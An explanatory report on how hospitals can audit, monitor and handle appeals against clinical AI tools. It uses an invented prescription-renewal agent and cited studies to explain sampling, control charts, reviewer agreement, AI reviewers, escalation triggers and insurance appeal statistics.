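How strict the pass mark should be depends on what happens when a tool fails the audit. If failure only means another 500 reviews, the board can be strict and accept some false alarms. If failure switches the agent off and sends 10,000 requests back to the pharmacists, the board will want stronger evidence. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping the tool, which lets a board use both approaches.

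Chance matters here, as it did for the small hospital with ten sepsis cases a year. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* compares a hospital where two of 42 pneumonia patients died with an imaginary one where 20 of 420 died. Both death rates are more than double the expected 2.06%. At the expected rate, the probability of at least that many deaths would be 21.4% at the first hospital and about 0.06% at the second.

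There is little agreement on where to set pass marks. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews and found that thresholds for action were poorly standardised, with little evidence from tools in routine care. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests figures for AI models that judge other AI. Their results on a fixed set of test cases should not move by more than 5%, and a formal review should follow if people override more than 15% of their judgments. A board could start with these figures, but a 15% override limit would be far too high for dangerous renewals.

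### Detecting a change

A pass mark treats each month separately. A *control chart* plots results over time and shows how far they normally vary, usually with limits three standard deviations above and below the average.

The chart can track any number in the log, including ones that need no human review. Suppose the agent normally refers 5% of its 2,500 weekly requests to a pharmacist, or 125. The standard deviation is √(2,500 × 0.05 × 0.95), about 11, so limits three standard deviations from the mean are roughly 92 and 158. If an update stops the agent from noticing unreadable letters and referrals fall to 80 a week, the chart will show the drop within a week.

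Simple counts have revealed faults in clinical AI. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email and control charts showed that two of the algorithms had stopped running. In one case, someone had renamed a type of MRI scan, so the images no longer reached the software. Such counts can show that something has changed, but not whether the output is correct.

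A control chart is slow to detect an increase in rare errors. The monthly random sample of 200 contains 0.4 errors on average, and the upper limit is 2.3, so the chart signals when a sample contains three or more. If the agent's error rate rises to 1%, the sample will contain two errors on average, and the chart will take about three months to signal.

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, can detect several slightly bad months in a row. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes it as a way to catch subtle, gradual changes. The board keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each month it adds the number of errors found and subtracts an allowance. The allowance here is 1, which is between the 0.4 errors expected in a good month and the 2 expected in a bad one. If the total falls below zero, the board resets it to zero.

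Suppose three monthly samples contain 2, 1 and 2 errors. The total goes to 1, stays at 1 and then reaches 2. If the board investigates whenever the total reaches 2, it does so in the third month, although no single month reached the control chart's limit. On average, this CUSUM takes 2.5 months to detect a rise to 1%, compared with 3.1 for the chart, but it gives a false alarm about every seven years instead of about every ten.

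Doctors may not know for months whether an output was right, so some systems apply the CUSUM to the AI's outputs instead. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tracks how often chest X-ray software reports each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. A rise could mean that the software has started reporting pneumonia in patients who don't have it, or that winter has brought more cases, so a person still has to look at the images.

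*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains why boards should not run an ordinary statistical test every week and act as soon as the results look significant. Each test could produce a significant result by chance, and if the testing continues indefinitely, a good tool is certain to fail eventually.

A *sequential test* accounts for repeated looks at the data. The simplest version, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, compares two possible error rates, such as 0.2% and 1%, using a score that starts at 1. A serious error is five times as likely at 1% as at 0.2%, so each one multiplies the score by 5. Each sound renewal multiplies it by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992. If the board acts only when the score reaches 20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever acting against an agent with an error rate of 0.2%, however often it checks.

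The score would reach 20 with two errors in the first 29 cases or three in the first 230. The board can also stop reviewing after 373 sound renewals in a row, when the score falls below 1/20, and accept that the error rate is closer to 0.2% than to 1%.

These calculations require randomly selected cases. Auditors who follow their suspicions from one case to the next can prove that a tool has a weakness, but Zhou and colleagues note that the results cannot be used to estimate its average performance. If such a search finds nothing, the tool may be sound, or the auditors may have looked in the wrong places.

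### Small groups of patients

A low overall error rate can hide serious failures in a small group of patients. Suppose 500 of the month's renewals are for patients with kidney disease, and ten of the 20 errors are among them. Their error rate is 2%, against about 0.1% for everyone else. A random sample of 200 renewals will include only about ten of theirs, and there is an 82% chance that none of those ten will contain an error.

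Ten clean cases provide almost no reassurance, because the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 26%. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, since the rule of three is too rough for such a small sample. If the pharmacist instead draws 150 renewals from the kidney patients, she has at least a 95% chance of including one of the errors. When she calculates the overall rate, she counts each of these cases as 500/150, or about 3.3, renewals so that oversampling this group does not distort the result.

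Checking many groups takes more reviews per group. With ten groups and 95% confidence for each, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 50%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) handles this kind of problem by dividing the permitted 5% by ten. Each group then needs 99.5% confidence, and the rule of three becomes a rule of 5.3. Showing that a group's error rate is below 1% would take about 530 cases without an error instead of 300.

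No monthly sample from a group of 40 patients will be large enough. The clinic can review every case, combine several months or pool its results with other clinics. If it cannot do any of these, it may be better to keep those patients away from the agent until it knows more.

### How often to audit

If the agent's error rate rises from 0.2% to 1%, the number of dangerous renewals goes from 20 a month to 100. A rise that begins just after a quarterly audit will cause 240 extra dangerous renewals before the next audit starts. With weekly audits, it would cause about 20.

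The clinics could audit more often without reviewing more cases by checking 200 random cases every month instead of 600 every quarter. A quarterly audit that signals at five errors has about a 72% chance of catching the rise at the first attempt, and the clinics would see about 335 extra dangerous renewals on average before the signal. Monthly audits would reduce this to about 250 with the control chart and 200 with the CUSUM. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error and that the rise begins right after an audit.

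Lange and colleagues ran their automated ratings of the Parkinson's chatbot's conversations once, after the 129 days had ended. They learned only then that a user had written about suicidal thoughts soon after a diagnosis and received no crisis contacts. They revised the emergency protocol within days, but the conversations were anonymous, so nobody could contact the user. Running the ratings every night would probably have cost little more, because the rating model had to process each conversation once in any case.

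Different checks can run on different schedules. At the Mayo Clinic, automatic alerts for technical failures go out daily, staff look for trends every week, and each algorithm has a full review once a year. Monitoring is much more intensive in the trial described in *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, where researchers read every AI conversation daily and two experts review a random 20% of responses each week. For the renewal agent, 20% would be 2,000 cases a month, ten times what the clinics can review.

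An update to the agent calls for an extra audit. If the rate of serious errors has risen to 1%, 300 random reviews in the first week after release give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The board can then reduce the sample as clean results accumulate, much as Utah did with its AI prescription renewals. Changes outside the software can also affect performance. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively little drift in a US veterans' health algorithm from 2016 to 2019, but treated the pandemic years separately as a period of sudden drift.

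The audit also has to happen before the data are deleted. The FAMOS chest X-ray system kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and at one of its two sites the researchers extracted the data too late to reanalyse them. A quarterly audit of that system would have missed about two-thirds of each quarter's raw data.

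## Judging the sampled cases

Someone must judge whether each sampled output was acceptable before the board can learn anything from the sample. Reviewers often disagree, and how the clinics set up the review can change the judgment.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose the woman's lisinopril renewal turns up in the monthly random sample. If the pharmacist reads the log entry from top to bottom, she will know within a minute that the agent renewed the drug and that the woman's potassium was high. She will then struggle to judge the decision as if she didn't know. A better procedure shows her the case in three stages and makes her commit to an answer at each stage before she opens the next:

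1. She sees the request and the whole patient record as it stood at 9:14 on 3 March, including the scanned letter. She writes down whether she would have renewed, refused or asked for more information.
2. She sees what the agent received and what it did. She compares this with the clinic's written rules for renewals, such as how recent a potassium test must be.
3. She sees what happened to the patient afterwards, decides whether the renewal contributed to any harm, and grades the case.

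Hiding the agent's decision at the start protects her from anchoring, which pulled the critical care physicians in the sepsis experiment towards the software's plan. Hiding the outcome protects her from *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was foreseeable once it has happened. If she knows the potassium result was abnormal, the unread letter will look like a glaring mistake, though she might have called it a technicality had the result been normal.

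Hindsight is hard to avoid when reviewers start from a bad outcome. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, studied a Dutch hospital committee that reviews the records of patients who died there. The committee counts harm from care as preventable if, "in retrospect", certain measures could have prevented it, a standard that makes a great deal of harm look preventable.

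Staged review will probably take longer than ten minutes a case. The clinics could use it only for the random sample and give flagged cases a shorter review.

### Three questions behind one agreement rate

An agreement rate merges three questions: whether the output was right, whether it was reasonable on the information available, and whether it caused harm. The answers can differ, as in these invented renewals of lisinopril:

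| What happened | Right? | Reasonable? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent received a letter it could not read and renewed anyway; potassium was high | No | No | Possibly |
| Another hospital found high potassium but never sent the result; the agent renewed | No | Yes | Possibly |
| The blood test was a year overdue and the agent renewed; potassium turned out normal | Yes | No | No |

The first case requires a repair to the agent, and the second requires a better link to the other hospital. The third also requires a repair, but a reviewer who looks only at outcomes will count it as a success.

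Reviewers of ordinary care already distinguish harm caused by care from substandard care. In *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a Dutch national study, reviewers judged whether the patient had suffered an unintended injury with consequences for their health, and whether care had caused it. They decided separately whether the care fell below the expected level.

If reviewers ask only whether the AI caused harm, they can miss a wrong output. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, evaluated AI Consult, which warns clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi about possible mistakes. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and the investigators found none in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. But in three of the reported cases, the AI had failed to suggest a safer alternative. One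 involved a drug that doctors should not give in the first three months of pregnancy.

### Severity scales

RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology, is the most widely used peer review programme for radiologists in North America. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O’Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes its scale, on which 0 is praise and 1 is agreement. Scores of 2 to 4 mean the first radiologist missed a diagnosis. The score is 2 if radiologists would not usually make that diagnosis, 3 if they usually should, and 4 if they almost always should.

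The scale measures how obvious the mistake was, not how dangerous it was. In O'Keeffe and colleagues' programme, one radiologist missed signs of poor blood supply to the heart and another reported a normal part of a kidney as a cyst, and both errors scored 3. RADPEER later added an option to mark a disagreement as clinically significant.

A board should therefore grade the possible harm separately. For renewals, the grades might be:

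| Grade | Harm that could reasonably follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No effect on the patient | The agent records the wrong reason for a correct renewal |
| Minor | Brief discomfort or an extra visit | It refuses a valid renewal of hay-fever tablets |
| Moderate | Temporary injury, or a need for treatment | It renews an old dose after a doctor lowered it |
| Severe | Hospital care, lasting injury or death | It renews lisinopril despite high potassium |

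Grading errors by the harm they could have caused, rather than the harm they did cause, keeps a serious error from being rated minor because the patient was lucky. But reviewers then have to estimate what might have happened, and their estimates will differ.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither reads the cases. *Kappa* measures agreement and corrects for this. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

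Klein and colleagues had the Dutch committee review 50 records again without seeing its earlier verdicts. Each time, the committee decided whether the patient had suffered an adverse event, meaning harm caused by care.

| | Second review: event | Second review: no event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review: event | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| First review: no event | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

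The committee reached the same verdict in both reviews for 41 of the 50 records, or 82%. It found an event in 50% of records the first time and 56% the second. If the two sets of verdicts had been unrelated, it would have found an event both times in 28% of records (0.50 × 0.56) and neither time in 22% (0.50 × 0.44), for a chance agreement of 50%.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

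Raw agreement is most misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two pharmacists read the same 200 renewals and each marks four as wrong, but only one renewal is marked by both. They agree on 194 of the 200, or 97%. Chance alone would give about 96%, so kappa is only 0.23. A board that saw only the 97% would not know that its reviewers mostly disagree about which renewals are wrong.

### How far reviewers of patient records agree

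Reviewers agree more about what happened than about whether it was preventable. For events that the committee found in both reviews, Klein and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.32 for agreement on preventability. When a different specialist had examined and presented the case in each review, kappa was 0.03, close to chance. That figure comes from only 11 cases, and the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.55.

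Reviewers also agree with their own earlier judgments much more than with each other's. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* reports a kappa of 0.74 when one team looked for drug-related harm in the same 25 patients a year apart, but 0.24 between different reviewers. If a single pharmacist judges all the renewals, her monthly figures may be consistent, but their level depends heavily on how strict she is. If someone stricter replaces her, the board's control chart could show a decline even though the agent has not changed.

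Experienced reviewers may agree more often. In *Quality of referrals and adherence to guidelines for adult patients*, a Norwegian study of head-injury referrals, kappa was 0.70 among three consultant radiologists and 0.43 among three residents. Clear questions probably also improve agreement. *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* reports a kappa of 0.58 for reviewers of Dutch family doctors' records who judged whether a preventable adverse event had occurred. Many of the incidents were concrete, such as a referral letter that was not ready when promised.

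Most review programmes settle disagreements by discussion, with mixed results. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues in which discussion raised kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, the kappas for three pairs of reviewers rose from 0.30, 0.33 and 0.14 to 0.62, 0.76 and 0.67 after they rated cases again.

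Higher agreement after a discussion does not show that the reviewers are now right, since one of them may have given in. The clinics should keep each reviewer's first verdict and calculate kappa from those.

In a trial at Penda, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) had two physicians independently judge each reported treatment failure, without seeing the AI's output or knowing whether the clinician had used it. The trial had a sensible procedure for settling disagreements, in which the two physicians discussed the case and a third decided if they still could not agree.

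### Radiologists who review their colleagues

O'Keeffe and colleagues built peer review into the software that radiologists at a Canadian practice used every day. When a patient came back for a new scan, the software sometimes prompted the radiologist to score a colleague's report on the previous scan. The reviewers agreed with 99.1% of 1,705 reports and found a clinically significant error in 0.6%. Other programmes using the same scale reported agreement of 95.6% to 97.1%.

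These rates seem too good. Some studies with blinded reviewers have found disagreement in 30% of cases or more. O'Keeffe and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that reviewers are reluctant to criticise their peers. They also cite a study in which some reviewers gave a report a score of 1 but criticised it in their written comments. The Canadian reviewers could also skip cases. They left 24% unscored, and one radiologist skipped 74%. If reviewers skip the complicated cases, the agreement rate rises even if nobody approves a bad report.

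A clinic that reviews its own AI could have the same problem, since the reviewing pharmacist may have helped choose the agent or may like the colleague who did. One way to blind her is to mix the agent's renewals with renewals that other pharmacists decided, and remove anything that shows which is which. The board can then also compare the agent's error rate with the pharmacists' error rate.

### Reviewers paid by the vendor

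Money can influence a review even when the reviewers are honest. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals began with physicians checking every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that these physicians worked for Doctronic, which makes the AI. The company also supplied the analyses of cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed. The risk ratings in those analyses went no higher than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

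A physician in that position knows which verdicts would help her employer, and many renewals could reasonably be judged either way. The state has since started an independent review. A hospital with less money could have outside clinicians re-rate a random subset of the sample without seeing the vendor's verdicts, then compare the two error rates.

### Why a second look at disagreements can only raise the rate

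In Utah, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases.

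If the first reviewer approves a share *a* of the cases and the second clears a share *r* of the rest, then:

final agreement rate = a + (1 − a) × r

Since *r* cannot be less than zero, the second review can never lower the rate. A rise from 91% to 97% means that the second physician cleared about two-thirds of the queries. If both reviewers tossed coins, the rate would still rise from 50% to 75%.

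According to the published data, the gap reflects normal disagreement between reviewers. That is reasonable, but physicians who disagree about the queries would also disagree about some of the approvals, and nobody reviewed the approvals again.

To correct for this, the second physician should also read a random sample of the approved cases. Suppose the first physician approves 910 of 1,000 renewals and queries 90, and the second clears 60 of the queries. The second physician also reads 91 of the approved renewals, one in ten, and objects to four. She would therefore probably object to about 40 of the 910. If her verdict is final, the agreement rate is about 93% (910 − 40 + 60, out of 1,000), compared with 97% without the sample.

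The 97% also covers only one of the three questions, whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had missed a scanned letter, a first physician who asked for a potassium test would have been protecting the patient. But if a second physician then found the file complete enough, the case would have been counted as an agreement.

### The Penda study

Korom and colleagues' study is one of the largest in which physicians judged care given with and without AI. It tested AI Consult, a tool that reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits.

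A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. They knew what resources the clinics had, so they could judge the care against what was possible there. They scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The researchers trained the physicians by video call and gave them an example of each score.

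Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors in all four areas. The last two columns give the reductions found when two of OpenAI's language models rated the visits.

| Area | Kappa between two physicians | Fewer errors, rated by physicians | Rated by GPT-4.1 | Rated by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 0.26 | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 0.29 | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 0.23 | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
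| Treatment | 0.22 | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

Despite the training and the examples, two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Random differences between raters largely average out over thousands of visits, so the low agreement weakens the comparison less than one might expect. Low agreement would matter much more if Penda used one physician's rating to discipline a clinician, or if a board used one to decide that a particular output was wrong.

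The physicians were also strict. The study's figures imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, whereas the Canadian radiologists disagreed with fewer than 1% of their colleagues' reports. The work is very different, but the review conditions also differed, because the Penda raters were blinded, did not know the clinicians, and had a detailed scoring guide.

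The main weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care. The largest gain was in history-taking, which raters can judge only from what the clinician wrote down.

OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters, took part in the analysis and made the model that AI Consult uses. Blinding the raters limits how much its involvement could have influenced individual scores, but an independent repeat of the study was still worthwhile.

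Agweyu and colleagues ran such a trial in 2025, funded by the Gates Foundation. Its panel of six Kenyan family physicians again rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients, which was not a significant difference. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate leaned in the tool's favour. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest benefit, so nobody yet knows whether the better ratings mean healthier patients.

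Patients' behaviour is not a reliable substitute for expert review. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. This may well be because patients are happier to leave with an antibiotic, even one they don't need.

The panel in the second trial also judged 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda's own quality team had earlier reviewed 99 outputs from a previous version and found none unsafe. The difference in results does not show that the team was lenient, because the versions and samples also differed. Even if the team judged every case correctly, finding no unsafe outputs among 99 is compatible with an unsafe rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

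### Language models as first-pass reviewers

The Penda study also tested how closely language models' ratings match physicians', and the results look encouraging at first. For history-taking, GPT-4.1's score was within one point of a physician's in 87.0% of ratings, while two physicians' scores were that close in 77.8%. On whether there was any error, agreement with physicians (kappa) was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3, slightly above the 0.26 between physicians.

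Agreement within one point is a low bar, because a rater who gives everyone a middling score will often meet it. A kappa of 0.3 is poor for a model or a physician. Newer models may do better, but a board cannot show that by comparing them with physicians who barely agree with one another.

The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did, especially for treatment. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as an explanation: a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians with the tool had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and two other OpenAI models then rated those notes. Alternatively, the models may have rated more consistently than the physicians, since random rating errors make two groups look more alike than they are. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

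An AI reviewer is least useful when it shares a blind spot with the AI it reviews, such as the unreadable letter. Using another company's model might help a little. Giving the reviewer an image of the letter would help more, because the reviewer would then have information the agent lacked. Fluent text is another likely blind spot, as with the German Parkinson's chatbot.

Before relying on an AI reviewer, the clinics should test it on cases with known answers. These can be real errors that a later event confirmed, errors that staff planted, and sound renewals that several pharmacists approved independently. Suppose the set has 100 serious errors and 400 sound renewals, and the reviewer flags 80 of the errors and 12 of the sound renewals. Its sensitivity is then 80% and its false alarm rate is 3%.

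The clinics should then check the model's results for each type of error separately. The model might catch 58 of 60 wrong doses but only 22 of 40 cases with missing information. If most of the agent's real mistakes come from missing information, the model will catch little more than half of them, despite its overall score of 80%. Planted errors make the overall score more misleading if staff choose mistakes that are easy to invent.

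Even at 80%, the reviewer would flag about 315 of the month's 10,000 renewals, and 16 of those would be serious errors. The pharmacist would need more than 50 hours to read all the flagged renewals, and she has 33. If she read 200 of them at random, she would find about ten serious errors, twice as many as she would with the simple triggers.

The clinics need to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates either model. They can also put some of the known cases, unmarked, in the pharmacist's own queue to find out whether she catches 95% of serious errors or 70%.

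## Escalating and appealing individual cases

When a pharmacist finds the woman's renewal in a monthly sample, somebody has to call the woman that day about her potassium. Somebody also has to find out why the agent continued without reading the letter, but fixing the problem can wait until the board's next meeting. Escalation sends a single case to a person with the authority to act on it, and an appeal lets a patient or clinician contest a decision.

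### Who can escalate a case

The agent starts most escalations at the invented clinics, referring about 125 requests a week to a pharmacist. A pharmacist who can't settle a request passes it to a physician, much as a second physician in Utah reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Other clinicians can also escalate a case, such as a kidney specialist who notices that the agent has renewed a drug she stopped. Patients can object to a refusal, and auditors can pass on errors they find in the log.

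The clinics need all of these routes because each one misses many problems. The agent refers only those its rules cover, the specialist sees only her own patients, and few patients object when they get the tablets they asked for.

Many escalated cases, like the woman's, concern both one patient and the tool. The clinics could therefore send each case both to a clinician who looks after the patient and to the medication-safety pharmacist, who decides whether other patients are at risk.

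*Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Palama, Kadiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals set escalation routes in advance, so that a warning reaches someone with the power to recalibrate or suspend the tool. Such warnings include gaps in performance between patient groups. The framework is based on published literature, so it is a recommendation, not a description of what hospitals do.

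### Where to set the trigger

An escalation trigger can use only what the clinic knows before the renewal takes effect. An emergency visit the following week is useful evidence for an auditor, but it comes too late to trigger escalation. The trigger should also run outside the agent where possible. For example, a simple program can detect that a file has no readable text, even if the agent ignores the problem.

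The table shows how three rules might affect a month's 10,000 renewals, of which 20 are seriously wrong. Each row adds one rule to those in the rows above, and a pharmacist spends ten minutes on each renewal the clinics hold.

| Hold the renewal if | Renewals held | Serious errors held | Serious errors let through | Pharmacist hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document has no readable text | 120 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
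| Or a blood test is overdue | 450 | 10 | 10 | 75 |
| Or the agent's confidence is below 95% | 2,400 | 15 | 5 | 400 |

The overdue-test rule takes 55 extra hours and holds four more errors, or about 14 hours per error. The confidence rule takes another 325 hours and holds five more, or 65 hours per error.

Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the errors are. If p is the chance that a renewal is seriously wrong, d the share of errors the pharmacist catches, H the cost of a serious error and c the cost of a review, holding the renewal is worthwhile when:

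p × d × H > c

Suppose a review costs $15, the pharmacist catches 70% of serious errors, and the board puts the cost of each such error at $5,000. The clinics should then hold any renewal with more than a 0.43% chance of being seriously wrong. Renewals with unreadable documents have a 5% chance and those added by the overdue-test rule have a 1.2% chance, so both rules meet the cut-off. Those added by the confidence rule have a 0.26% chance, so that rule doesn't. If the board puts the cost at $10,000 per error, the cut-off falls to 0.21% and the confidence rule meets it too. The board should debate the cost it assigns to an error openly, with its patient members, because that figure determines which errors the clinics will accept.

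A cautious trigger can stop fewer errors if it escalates more cases than reviewers have time to check. If the clinics have only 100 pharmacist hours a month for escalations, 2,400 cases get two and a half minutes each. Suppose the pharmacist catches 70% of serious errors in ten minutes but only 40% in two and a half. With all three rules, she stops six of the 15 errors held. With only the first two, she has ten minutes for each case and stops seven of ten. If she spends ten minutes on each case under all three rules, the queue grows by 1,800 cases a month and patients run out of tablets.

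The clinics should therefore decide in advance what to do when the queue gets too long, such as adding staff or closing the agent to new requests for a day. Otherwise somebody under pressure will probably loosen the trigger without telling the board. A few triggers should apply regardless of workload. When a chatbot user writes about suicidal thoughts, as some users of the German Parkinson's chatbot did, a person needs to respond at once.

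### A design for appeals

US health insurance offers a working model for parts of an appeals procedure. Insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Patients and their clinicians can appeal a refusal. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, describes several of the rules in the right-hand column below. Some of these rules apply to Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

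| Part of the design | Proposal for the clinics | What exists in insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | The patient, someone acting for her, or a clinician who treats her | Patients and their clinicians may appeal |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours, or before the tablets run out if that is sooner | In 2025, insurers had 72 hours for a first decision |
| Routine deadline | Seven days | In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers had 14 days for a first decision |
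| Who decides | One physician for urgent cases; a physician, a pharmacist and a patient member for routine ones | The insurer reviews its own denial first |
| If the answer is still no | An outside physician reviews the case automatically | Medicare Advantage has automatic outside review; Medicaid managed care and federal Marketplace plans do not |
| Effect on later cases | The board turns the reasons into a rule for the agent | No counterpart described by KFF |

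For insurers, a case is generally urgent if the normal wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover. The clinics could use the same test. The rule that bars people from hearing appeals against their own decisions should also bar anyone who reports to the agent's owner.

The panel should decide afresh instead of asking only whether the first decision was reasonable. Suppose the agent refuses to renew the woman's lisinopril because her last visit was 13 months ago, and a pharmacist upholds the refusal. A deferential reviewer would see that the clinic requires a visit every 12 months and uphold it too. A physician deciding afresh would read the whole record, including the scanned letter, and find the high potassium. She would also refuse the renewal, but for a much better reason, and would bring the woman in for a blood test that afternoon.

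Deferring to the first decision would be quicker and more consistent. Reviewers of patient records disagree so often that some reversals will happen only because the second physician was more lenient. But deference makes sense when the first decision-maker weighed the case carefully, and here the first decision may have been an automatic refusal that someone approved in a hurry. The panel should still apply the clinics' written rules. If it thinks a rule is wrong, it can help the patient and ask the board to change the rule.

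Besides answering yes or no, a panel should be able to order a few days' supply of medication while it gathers information, correct an error in the record, and keep the agent away from a patient whose case it handles badly. If the agent looks dangerous to other patients, the panel should go straight to the person on call who can suspend it.

### From one ruling to a rule

A successful appeal helps one patient, perhaps only once. Suppose the panel lets another patient with a 13-month gap have his tablets because a pharmacy measured his blood pressure last month. The agent will refuse him again at his next renewal unless somebody changes its instructions.

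The panel should write down its reason in searchable terms. Staff then search the log for other refusals on the same ground. They might find 60, of which only this one was appealed. The board decides whether the panel's reason should apply generally. If so, staff revise the agent's instructions, run the agent on old requests to see which other decisions change, and release the revision under a new version number. In the meantime, a pharmacist handles refusals of this type.

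A single ruling should not automatically change the rule. Nearly all appeals are against refusals, so a board that relaxed a rule after every successful appeal would gradually lead the agent to approve too many renewals. The test on old requests should include some that the agent was right to refuse.

### What insurance appeals have found

In 2024, the latest year with a full count of appeals, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their clinicians appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. These figures cover all prior authorization decisions, whether or not the insurer used AI.

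In 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which cover 69% of members, denied an average of 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed an average of 67% of appealed denials, according to KFF. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, and KFF weighted these averages by each insurer's membership, so the drop from 80.7% does not show that reversals became less common.

Reversal rates also vary a lot between insurers. In 2025, Centene reversed more than 90% of the Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed, and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. A reversal may only mean that the doctor has now sent a missing document, so Centene's higher rate does not necessarily mean that it makes worse first decisions. The inspector general of the US health department has also suggested that automatic outside review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look harder at their own denials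 on appeal. If so, a high reversal rate may partly reflect a good appeals system.

### Why reversals do not give the error rate

The reversal rate on appeal doesn't show what share of all denials are wrong, because nobody has checked the denials that patients didn't appeal. Suppose patients appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and reviewers reverse 80 of those 100. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% (80 of 1,000), if the other 900 were all correct, to 98% (980 of 1,000), if they were all wrong.

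In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and reviewers reverse a share *r* of those, the true share of wrong denials lies between:

a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, this gives a range from about 9% to 98%. Even this range assumes every appeal reached the right answer. If some reversals were due only to late paperwork, the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable in those cases, and the lower figure would fall.

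The answer depends on who appeals, as two invented insurers with identical appeals records show:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials out of 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 80 (40% of them) | 80 (10% of them) |
| Appeals against correct denials | 20 (2.5% of them) | 20 (10% of them) |
| Reversals | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

At insurer A, patients with a strong case are much more likely to appeal than those with a weak one, perhaps because their doctors encourage them. At insurer B, the strength of a patient's case doesn't affect whether they appeal. Patients with strong cases could even be less likely to appeal than others, if the sickest patients have the strongest cases and the least energy to fight. An oversight board can distinguish the two insurers only by auditing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

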